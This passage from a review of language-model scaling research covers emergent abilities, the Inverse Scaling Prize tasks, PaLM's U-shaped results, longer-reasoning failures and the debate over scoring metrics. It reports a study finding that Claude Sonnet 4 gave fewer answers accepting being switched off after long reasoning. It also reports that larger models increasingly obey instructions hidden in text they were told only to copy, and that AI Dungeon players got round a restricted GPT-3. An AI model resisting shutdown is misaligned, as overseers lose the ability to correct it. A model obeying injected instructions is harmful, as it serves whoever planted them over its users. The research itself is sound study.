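In instruction tuning, developers train a model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, hoping it will then follow instructions for tasks it has not seen. In Google's FLAN experiments, instruction tuning lowered performance in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved it at 68 billion.

In the scratchpad method, developers train a model to write out the intermediate results of a calculation, such as the running digits and carries of a long addition. The method began to help models add eight-digit numbers at only 40 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3 needed to add three-digit numbers from examples in a prompt.

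The survey also includes a method for checking confidence, in which a model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that the answer is true. In experiments at Anthropic, only the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, did better with this method than with the usual one of comparing the probabilities of different answers.

The survey gives the following scales for these methods and three related ones:

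| Method | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad, eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Instruction tuning | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought, mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Estimating whether its own answer is true | Anthropic model | 52 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought, StrategyQA (questions needing several steps) | PaLM | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
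| Chain of thought without solved examples | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Explanations after the answers in the prompt | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |

The compute figures differ by a factor of more than 5,000, mainly because of the scratchpad. Most of the others fall between 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest models of several families used about that much compute, so methods that worked only on a family's largest model would fall in that range. The clustering is therefore not evidence of a common threshold.

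These results are a problem for developers who test ideas on small models first. A team that tried instruction tuning on an 8-billion-parameter model would have seen performance fall and might have abandoned the method. Forecasting is also harder, because predicting a planned model's scores requires predicting which methods people will use with it.

### How instruction following reached smaller models

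Instruction tuning soon worked on smaller models. Wei and colleagues report that another group obtained similar behaviour by training an 11-billion-parameter model, about a sixth of the size at which the FLAN experiments had first shown a benefit. The model was based on T5, a Google design that uses one part of the network to read the input and another to write the output. Models of this type usually do better after extra training than left-to-right models, according to the survey.

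T5 reads its input in both directions, and Google trained it with a denoising objective. Brown and colleagues had thought these two features might help GPT-3 with Word in Context. That task turned out not to require them, but they may well have helped a smaller model follow instructions. The two groups also used different collections of tasks, so the design cannot fully explain the smaller model's success.

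OpenAI went further with InstructGPT, whose training included examples of good answers and people's comparisons of the model's outputs. The survey reports that human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to much larger models across a wide range of uses. This test differed from FLAN's, so the result does not show that FLAN's method would have worked at that size. Still, it showed within months that a useful instruction-following model did not need 68 billion parameters.

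The survey therefore lists, for each ability, the smallest compute or model size at which someone had demonstrated it with a particular model and method. Wei and colleagues describe lowering these thresholds as a research goal. A safety rule that applied only above such a size could miss smaller models that acquired the ability later.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

The 2022 reports use words such as "sudden" and "unpredictable" in three senses. An ability is abrupt if scores stay nearly flat over a range of model sizes and then rise steeply. It is unforeseen if researchers did not expect a model of that size to have it. It is undiscovered if a model has it but nobody has tried an input that reveals it.

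Scores on three-digit addition rose abruptly, but the evidence that the rise was unforeseen is weaker. Brown and colleagues devised the tests and ran them on finished models, and Ganguli and colleagues cite no earlier forecast that the results contradicted. An abrupt rise can also be foreseeable when similar models have already shown it, as Ye and colleagues found with BIG-bench's modified arithmetic task.

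Word in Context is better evidence of an unforeseen ability, because Brown and colleagues had published a different explanation for the failure before PaLM succeeded. But they offered it only as a possibility and did not forecast how a larger model would score.

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, is an example of an ability that had gone undiscovered. Its developers had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that made it discuss any subject, which in effect gave them access to all of GPT-3's abilities. The model had not grown, and testing more models would not have revealed the problem. The compass task is partly another example, because GPT-3 had existed since 2020 but researchers first had to think of the test.

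Both papers sometimes mix these meanings. Ganguli and colleagues refer to "abrupt emergence" when discussing their experiment on predicting reoffending. Yet they describe accuracy as increasing with model size, and the racial disparity as increasing smoothly from about 12 billion parameters, so "undiscovered" would fit better. Wei and colleagues call emergent abilities unpredictable both because extrapolation would have missed them and because nobody knows the full range of tasks a model can perform from a prompt.

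Developers can check whether a rise is really abrupt by training models of intermediate sizes, and whether it was unforeseen by recording forecasts in advance. Finding undiscovered abilities requires more varied tests of the finished model.

Chain-of-thought prompting involved more than one of these problems. Its benefit appeared only in large models, and no one could see that benefit until researchers had invented the prompt. A forecaster who had correctly predicted LaMDA's scores on word problems under ordinary prompting would still have underestimated how well it could do with chain-of-thought prompting, without further training.

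## When did larger models do worse, and when did the decline reverse?

On some tasks, larger models scored lower than smaller ones, so even a forecast that a larger model would do no worse could be wrong. Researchers call this pattern inverse scaling. The hand labellers had found it on five BIG-bench tasks, and a public contest collected more examples in 2022. By November of that year, tests on larger models had shown that on several of the contest's tasks, scores fell only up to a certain model size and then rose again.

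### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran the contest to find tasks on which models get worse as their loss falls, and they describe it in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They expected such tasks to exist because a language model learns to predict what people write, including clichés, mistakes and falsehoods. A model that predicts text better may therefore reproduce these more faithfully, which isn't what someone asking it a question wants.

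Each entry to the Inverse Scaling Prize included at least 300 test questions with answers, an argument for the task's importance, and a graph of GPT-3's scores at different sizes. Reviewers marked entries from 1 to 5 on six points: how clearly scores fell, how harmful failure could be, how much the task revealed about where and why models fail, how new it was, how surprising the decline was, and how well the questions covered the task. Entrants might have picked questions that happened to confuse GPT-3, so the organisers also tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Marking right answers as wrong can also make larger models appear to do worse, so paid workers answered at least 50 questions from each winning task. They agreed with the entrant's answers at least 98% of the time.

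The contest received 99 entries over two rounds, and eleven won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers gave no second prizes ($20,000) and no grand prize ($100,000). Many of the entries that showed inverse scaling lacked convincing enough evidence that the failure would matter in the real world.

The models ranged from 1.6 million to 280 billion parameters, and their training used from about 4 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Six series were trained only to predict text: GPT-2, GPT-3, Meta's OPT, Gopher, Chinchilla and one from Anthropic. Three others were also trained to give more useful answers. The organisers later added results for PaLM and GPT-4.

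### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues grouped the eleven winning tasks by what they thought had caused the decline:

| Task | What the model should do | Competing wrong answer | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included | Correct the mistake | Strong prior |
| Memo Trap | Give a familiar saying a new ending | Give the usual ending | Strong prior |
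| Redefine | Use a new meaning that the prompt gives to a symbol | Use the usual meaning | Strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | Copy text without obeying instructions inside it | Obey them | Strong prior |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid logical conclusion | Reject it | Unwanted imitation |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continue it | Distractor task |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Ignore the "not" | Distractor task |
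| Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant figures | Round to decimal places | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Choose new information that helps answer a question | Choose information already given | Distractor task |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome | Misleading examples |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a simple equation | Copy the latest answer in the prompt | Misleading examples |

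A strong prior is a model's tendency to reproduce what it learned in training even when the prompt asks for something else. In the Memo Trap task, a prompt might ask for a version of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ends in "heavy". Larger models have learned the saying better and are more likely to end it with "fonder". Scores fell as models got larger in most model families, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

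Modus Tollens is the only winning task that McKenzie and colleagues attribute to imitation of human errors. It tests arguments such as "If it is raining, the street is wet; the street is not wet; therefore it is not raining." People often get this form of argument wrong, so the training text probably contains the same mistake. The right answer to every question in the task is "Yes", so a model that always answered "Yes" would score 100% without any logic. In most model families, small models scored close to 100% and large ones close to 0%. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were probably this extreme because every question has the same right answer. The decline may therefore show only that the models' default answer changed from "Yes" to "No" as they got larger.

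A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the intended one. NeQA inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions, and the distractor task is to answer them without the "not". When the question is what a beagle is not a type of, small models choose at random. Larger models associate beagles with dogs but fail to account for the negation, so they choose "dog" over "pigeon".

The last cause is solved examples that are correct but fit more than one rule. In Hindsight Neglect, the task is to decide whether a person was right to take a bet. A bet with a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of losing $50 loses $35 on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the person happens to win. In all ten solved examples in the prompt, the person won the good bets and lost the bad ones. A model could therefore infer that taking a bet was right whenever the person won. That rule gives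 the wrong answer to every test question, because there the person loses the good bets and wins the bad ones.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed these causes as hypotheses after seeing the results, and did not test them by training models on altered data. Training models to follow instructions did not reliably help either. On the Resisting Correction task, the decline was steeper in two of the model series trained this way.

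### What happened with PaLM

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on the PaLM family, with the contest's own prompts and scoring. Jason Wei had also led the survey of emergent abilities. The largest PaLM model had about four and a half times as much training compute as any model in the contest. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Label |
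|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
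| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Rising |

The remaining task, Prompt Injection, uses loss instead of accuracy, and Wei and colleagues labelled it inverse. In total, performance declined and then improved on six of the eleven tasks, did not recover on four, and improved throughout on one. Average accuracy over the ten tasks in the table was 53% for the smallest model, 36% and 40% for the middle two, and 56% for the largest.

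"U-shaped" means only that scores rose after falling. The largest model still did worse than the smallest on four of the six U-shaped tasks, and clearly did better on the other two, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. McKenzie and colleagues raise a similar objection about Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. The labels also required judgement. On Prompt Injection, loss rose from 0.3 to 2.2 over the first three models and then fell to 1.7, which could equally count as a partial recovery.

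The decline in each U-shaped curve depends heavily on the smallest model, which was trained on only 40 billion tokens, while the other three were trained on 780 billion. The next model up also used about 150 times as much training compute. Modus Tollens, with its one-sided answers, accounts for 10 of the 16 points by which the average fell between those two models. The evidence for the later recovery is stronger because the three larger models were trained on the same amount of text. They scored 20%, 45% and 88% on Hindsight Neglect.

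### How an easier wrong rule can produce a U

Wei and colleagues suggest that distractor tasks explain the U shape. Small models can do neither the intended task nor the distractor, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the intended task.

Suppose a test asks which of two decimals is larger, such as 0.9 or 0.11. A model might compare the digits after the point as if they were whole numbers. It would then choose 0.11, because 11 is more than 9. The test's author has chosen every pair so that this rule gives the wrong answer. Three invented models take the test:

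| Model | Uses wrong rule | Uses right rule | Guesses | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Medium | 40% | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Large | 0% | 70% | 30% | 85% |

The medium model gets every question wrong when it uses the wrong rule and half of them right when it guesses, so it scores 30%. The large model gets 70% of the questions right by using the correct rule and another 15% by guessing, so it scores 85%. Someone who had tested only the small and medium models would see the score fall by 20 points and might expect the next model to score about 10%.

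The medium model's score is a reason to doubt that forecast. On a two-option test with many questions, a model that only guessed would score close to 50%. A score of 30% means the model can tell the options apart but tends to choose the wrong one. A forecaster who noticed this could look for the rule behind the wrong answers and ask whether a better model would stop using it, though the score alone can't show when that would happen.

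Wei and colleagues call their account speculative. They listed a possible distractor task for each of the eleven tasks but did not measure how well the models performed it. The account fits Hindsight Neglect well. The smallest PaLM model scored near 50% and the next size up scored 20%, which is what a model would score if it judged 60% of the bets by their outcome and guessed on the rest.

This explanation fits Resisting Correction less well, because the smallest model was right 93% of the time and so could not have been guessing. A strong prior explains that task better. A small model may copy an odd sentence faithfully because it has learned less about what normal sentences look like. McKenzie and colleagues find it harder to predict whether larger models would recover on such tasks. The models might learn when to give priority to the prompt, or what they learned in training might dominate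 even more.

### Effects of examples and reasoning steps

Wei and colleagues also tested whether better prompts would help PaLM. In one experiment, they put a solved example before each question, drawn at random from the same task. In another, they used one fixed example for every question, and in a third they turned that example into a chain-of-thought prompt. For the largest model, the percentages of correct answers were:

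| Task | Original prompt | Random example | Fixed example | Fixed example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 40.0 | 52.7 | 61.7 | 89.0 |
| Memo Trap | 40.2 | 57.8 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Modus Tollens | 76.0 | 50.5 | 78.4 | 100.0 |
| Sig Figs | 59.9 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 32.5 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 88.3 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 97.1 |
| Resisting Correction | 82.7 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 0.1 | 24.4 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
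| Into the Unknown | 36.7 | 47.9 | 47.5 | 83.4 |
| Redefine | 44.1 | 69.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 90.6 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 64.5 |

When the prompt included one random example, scaling became U-shaped or flat on all four tasks where PaLM had kept getting worse with size. Wei and colleagues conclude that even one demonstration is enough to change the trend. But on Pattern Match Suppression, using the fixed example instead of a random one returned the largest model's score to 0.2% and the task to inverse scaling.

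Adding reasoning steps to the example had larger effects. The largest model's score rose by 27 points on NeQA and 36 on Into the Unknown, but fell by 40 on Sig Figs. With reasoning steps, every PaLM model scored above 99% on Modus Tollens.

These experiments also changed the scoring. With the original prompts, the researchers compared the probabilities of the listed options. When prompted to reason, the model had to write its answer, and only an exact match counted. The smallest model did badly under these conditions, falling from 96% to 1% on Resisting Correction. Some curves now slope upward partly because the small models got worse, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge for Redefine. They also describe performance on Pattern Match Suppression as improving steadily with size, although the 8-billion-parameter model scored 87% and the largest 52%.

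The researchers wrote the examples by hand for each task, which requires knowing what the model tends to get wrong. Most people don't include solved examples when they use a language model, so the scores with the original prompts remain relevant.

### Hindsight Neglect and GPT-4

Hindsight Neglect became the best known of the eleven tasks because of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023. After describing successful forecasts of some of GPT-4's results, OpenAI cautions that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and gives Hindsight Neglect, from the Inverse Scaling Prize, as an example. Accuracy on the task fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. OpenAI presented this as a reversal of the trend, similar to the one in PaLM.

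McKenzie and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the earlier models. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, training compute, data or design, so outsiders could not tell which of these had changed. It was also unclear whether the tested version had received further training on human feedback. GPT-4 did better than its predecessors on this task, but it is impossible to tell from the graph whether scale was the reason. As with Word in Context, the rise within the PaLM family is better evidence about scale.

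OpenAI privately gave the organisers results for two versions of GPT-4 on five contest tasks other than Hindsight Neglect. Both versions did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra. Results on Pattern Match Suppression were mixed, and both versions scored below chance on Memo Trap. OpenAI's example alone could therefore mislead readers into thinking that a sufficiently advanced model had overcome inverse scaling in general.

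The reversal on Hindsight Neglect was partly foreseeable. Wei and colleagues had reported the same reversal in PaLM four months before GPT-4's release. Someone relying only on the earlier GPT models would have predicted another fall in performance, but PaLM's results gave good reason to expect a rise.

### When improvement turns into decline

On the Prompt Injection task, performance first improved with model size and then declined. The model has to copy or capitalise a text and ignore any instructions in it. The same problem arises when a developer gives a model emails or web pages to process, since these may contain instructions from whoever wrote them.

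The smallest models could not even do the copying. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP, when models could follow the pattern in the examples. Beyond that, it got worse in every family because the models began to obey the instructions inside the text. McKenzie and colleagues call this inverted-U scaling. Developers wanted models to follow instructions, but this ability had made them easier to misdirect. The models that did worst were in two of the series with extra training.

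This task was scored by the loss on the correct output. That loss can rise because a model starts to assign the wrong output a higher probability than the correct one, or because it already did and the gap widens. The curve therefore doesn't show how often a model would have obeyed.

Trends also reversed during the training of individual models. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's models at 15 points during training, from about 34 million tokens to 400 billion. On Redefine, Memo Trap and Repetitive Algebra, the larger models' accuracy rose and then fell. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's accuracy changed direction more than once. Each model's size and design stayed the same throughout training, so differences between model families can't explain these reversals.

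### Trends with the wrong sign

A reversal can make a forecast wrong about whether performance will rise or fall, whereas a sudden jump makes it too low. On Hindsight Neglect, PaLM's score fell from 47% to 20% between the two smallest models. A straight line through those scores, plotted against the logarithm of compute, reaches zero before the 540-billion-parameter model, which scored 88%. On Prompt Injection, a forecaster who had tested models only up to 10²¹ FLOP would have expected larger ones to become more resistant, but they became less resistant.

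The second kind of error is more dangerous, because it could lead a developer to expect that a safety problem will disappear with scale. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody knows how to predict the scale at which a trend will reverse, and that a trend that has reversed once may reverse again. Even a trend that closely fits the models already tested may reverse in larger ones.

The contest can't show how common such errors are, because entrants searched for tasks on which scores fell and reviewers chose the clearest cases. BIG-bench, which was not assembled to find such tasks, contained few of them. The contest's selection also made later recoveries more likely, because scores on some of the chosen tasks may have been close to their lowest point with the contest's largest models.

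### Declines on ordinary benchmarks

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling in tests that nobody had designed to produce it. They tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions about images. They divided the benchmarks into narrow categories, such as reassembling a picture or organic chemistry, and compared every smaller model with every larger one in its family. They counted a case of inverse scaling if the category had at least 20 questions and the smaller model came out ahead by at least five.

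Larger models did worse in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. In 87% of the affected combinations of model family and category, scores went both up and down as models grew. On a jigsaw test, Qwen3-VL's 4-billion-parameter model scored 84% and its 30-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is a questionable example of a larger model. But a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters also scored 22 points below the 4-billion-parameter model.

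Many of the 375 cases could be due to chance. Only 133 are statistically significant at the 5% level, before correcting for the number of comparisons. That is 1.3% of all comparisons, and up to 5% could reach significance by chance if model size made no difference. The total is weak evidence, although chance can't explain the largest gaps. Models in one family may also differ in training data or in how they process images, so size may not be the cause even where the gap is real.

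Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that small language models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems. Hakim attributes this to large models' longer answers. Limiting answer length on these problems raised large models' accuracy by 26 points and lowered small models' by 3. But Hakim had picked the problems because large models failed on them, so almost any prompt change might have helped those models. A test on problems chosen differently would have been more convincing.

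### Longer reasoning, worse answers

By 2025, developers were also improving results by having models reason at length before answering. This adds another kind of scale, the computation a model performs in use. Forecasters have to account for it separately, because the same trained model can score differently depending on how long it reasons.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt states that someone has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical puzzles, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. With five distractions in the prompt and no set reasoning length, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest.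 The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Solved examples largely corrected this, as they had on many of the contest's tasks.

In some experiments, the researchers told the model how much to reason. In others, they sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter with the longer ones. Comparing sampled answers can't show that length causes errors, because a model that has already made a mistake may write more while trying to fix it. On a set of logic puzzles, all nine models did worse in their longer answers, but several improved when told to reason more. The fruit-counting result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence because accuracy fell under both methods.

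Longer reasoning also changed some answers about safety. In a test that asked models questions such as whether they would accept being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave accepting answers 60% of the time without extended reasoning and 47% of the time with the most reasoning. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Gema and colleagues highlighted this test because its pattern was clear. Most of the other 14 safety tests showed flat or noisy results.

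Tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize showed little decline with longer reasoning, so increasing model size and increasing reasoning length seem to cause different failures. Training can also change the effect of reasoning length. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model not yet trained to reason became much less accurate when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps and penalised unnecessary length, accuracy peaked at 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

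## Were the jumps in the models or in the way they were scored?

A score can jump even when a model improves steadily. Most of the tests behind the 2022 reports gave no partial credit, so gradual progress could go unrecorded until a model was nearly good enough to answer correctly. In their survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues looked for progress that the scores had not shown. A year later, other researchers argued that the scoring had created most of the jumps.

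### Progress that accuracy missed

Wei and colleagues took six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. Three required written answers (modified arithmetic, phonetic transliteration and word unscrambling) and three were multiple choice. For each task, they plotted LaMDA's loss on the correct answers beside its usual score. If the loss fell across the small models while the score stayed flat, those models were improving in a way the score did not show.

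The loss fell on all six tasks, even at model sizes where the scores were close to chance. On the three written tasks, the loss began to fall faster at about the size where the score began to rise sharply.

The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret, because the loss on the wrong options fell too. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 99% on one two-option question and 1% on another, while a larger model gives it 60% and 40%. Both models get one question right. The average loss on the right option falls from 2.31 to 0.71, and the average loss on the wrong option falls by the same amount. The larger model is less overconfident but no better at identifying the right option. On the three real tasks, the probabilities of right and wrong options diverged only once models reached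 a certain size, and accuracy rose at that size too.

According to the survey, small models improved in ways that the scores did not reflect, but the loss curves gave no straightforward way to predict where the scores would rise.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether partial credit removed the jumps. They plotted three tasks with written answers, a slightly different set from the three above, under every metric that BIG-bench provided, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit. The jumps remained under every metric, so they concluded that exact matching did not fully explain them.

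However, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that scores can also change abruptly on metrics that give partial credit. BLEU multiplies together its scores for matching runs of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching run of four words scores zero. Even a three-word answer identical to the reference can score zero. In simulations, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. The survey's check therefore doesn't rule out the scoring as a cause of the jumps.

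### Five tokens in a row

The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues begins with the loss on a single token. If that loss falls smoothly as models grow, the probability p of getting the token right rises smoothly, because p = exp(−loss). Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and scores 1 only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability p, whatever happens to the others, then

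accuracy ≈ p^L

An alternative is to count the wrong tokens. Their average number is L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of five tokens, the two scores look like this:

| Probability of each token (p) | Loss per token | All five right (p⁵) | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
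| 0.97 | 0.03 | 86% | 0.15 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 corrects one token per answer on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first increase adds 14 percentage points to accuracy and the second adds 42. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With ten tokens, the four accuracies would be 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 74%.

Small test sets exaggerate the contrast. When p is 0.2, a model gets about one five-token answer in 3,000 right, so it will almost always score zero on a test of 100 questions. Even then, the formula produces a steep but continuous S-shaped curve. The curve looks like a sudden jump only if it is drawn through a few widely spaced models, and Schaeffer and colleagues list having so few models as another cause.

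Multiple-choice scoring can be even more abrupt. If a model gives the right option a probability of 45% on every two-option question and a slightly larger model gives it 55%, accuracy goes from 0% to 100%. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20. Real questions differ in difficulty, so a real model would not pass 50% on all of them at once.

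Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps in image models by changing only the scoring. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed limit, the score rose sharply at a certain size. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that one did so on any particular language task.

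The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every token is equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is true. When adding numbers, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong.

One rough check is to run the formula backwards on the three-digit additions that Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3. If every answer consisted of three equally hard digits, the share of digits that a model got right would be the cube root of its accuracy:

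| Parameters | Whole answer right | Implied share of digits right | Implied loss per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 20% | 1.63 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 21% | 1.57 |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% | 0.83 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% | 0.07 |

The rise from 21% to 44% to 93% is much less dramatic than the rise in whole answers, but it is still uneven. The implied loss barely changes between the first two models, then halves when the model doubles in size, which a single power law would not produce. The calculation is crude, because many of the sums have four digits and a token can cover more than one digit. It suggests that exact matching explains much of the size of this jump but perhaps not all of its suddenness.

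### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then made available, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. When only exact answers counted, scores jumped for answers of four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. They report that performance improved smoothly by this measure.

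They also generated more test questions. With the larger tests, every model scored above chance even when only exact answers counted, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. The small models had a slight ability that shorter tests could miss.

The evidence for smooth improvement is weaker because it rests on four models. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. GPT-3's addition scores had begun to climb at 13 billion parameters, but the model of that size was not available.

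In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci dispute the rescored plots, citing irregularities in the supposedly smooth curves and the lack of error bounds or statistical tests. They also object to the logarithmic axis on which Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy from the larger tests. On such an axis, a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% takes up only about as much room as a rise from 1% to 10%. The objection is fair, because although the logarithmic plot reveals that small models score above zero, the gain at the largest size is still very large.

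Berti and colleagues also object to edit distance itself. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong, so its edit distance is small, yet it is out by 7,000. They conclude that the metric gives good scores to answers that look similar to the right one, whether or not the arithmetic is sound. Edit distance is therefore a poor measure of usefulness, but it is still a reasonable way to test a claim about the probability of individual tokens, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to do.

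People who use a model often need the whole answer to be right. One wrong digit makes an invoice wrong, and one misplaced symbol can stop a program from running. For these users, a rise from 3% to 86% is a real change in what the model is good for, even if the model improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best metric depends on what people want, and knew of no research on whether human judgements of quality have similar thresholds.

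### The metrics behind the BIG-bench jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query LaMDA or PaLM directly, so they analysed published results. They reasoned that if a model really gained an ability suddenly, the jump should appear under any sensible metric. BIG-bench's tasks used 39 preferred metrics in total. Using the benchmark's abruptness score, the researchers found possible jumps under at most five of them. Hand-labelled jumps appeared under only four, and more than 92% of those jumps occurred under multiple-choice grade or exact string match.

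That percentage is hard to interpret without the same figure for tasks that improved smoothly. If those tasks used the same two metrics just as often, the metrics could not explain why only some tasks jumped. Berti and colleagues add that the analysis counted a jump only when the abruptness score exceeded 100, a threshold they consider too strict.

Schaeffer and colleagues could test this more directly on LaMDA because its outputs were published. They used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared.

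Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, reply that a Brier score can improve without any learning. For multiple-choice questions, the score adds up the squared errors on all the options, and lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always chooses A with complete certainty scores 1.5 on average, if each letter is right equally often. A model that gives every option 25% scores half that, 0.75, yet neither has learned to connect questions to their answers. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing and ignore improvements that do not get below it.

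They calculated what guessing would score on the four LaMDA tasks in the rescored plots and concluded that only the largest model did better. If they are right, much of the smooth improvement came from models becoming less overconfident, as in the multiple-choice loss curves that Wei and colleagues had drawn. Their calculation assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, which is a guess.

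### Gaps between the tested models

Neither side could settle the shape of the curves with so few large models. The training figures that Wei and colleagues list show how far apart the two largest members of each family were:

| Family | Second-largest model (parameters) | Largest model (parameters) | Increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 69 billion | 137 billion | 4.6 times |
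| PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 8.7 times |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14 times |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 times |

Training compute doubled more than five times between Gopher's two largest models. If the MMLU score had risen evenly from just under 30% to 60%, each doubling would have added about six points, too few to be called a jump.

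Wide gaps between model sizes can't explain GPT-3's steep rise in accuracy on two-digit addition between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. The answers have only two or three digits, so exact-match scoring can explain less of this rise than it can for longer sums.

In a 2025 analysis described by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang examined two sets of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, and found no sharp transitions on any of twelve benchmarks. Average scores changed gradually with model size, sometimes in waves, and on three of the harder benchmarks they fell among the largest models. This shows that size alone does not produce a jump at the same point in every model. But pooling so many models would blur any jumps that occurred at different sizes in different families, so the analysis is weak evidence about whether scores can jump within a single family.

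### A smooth curve can still be hard to forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the rescored improvements as "smooth, continuous, predictable", which combines two claims. A curve is smooth if neighbouring models have similar scores, which anyone can check once the models exist. It is predictable, in the sense that matters to a forecaster, if someone who had seen only the smaller models could have estimated the larger model's score. The GPT-3 and BIG-bench experiments address smoothness. The researchers correctly predicted how changing the metric would alter the scores of existing models, but they did not set a larger model aside and forecast its score.

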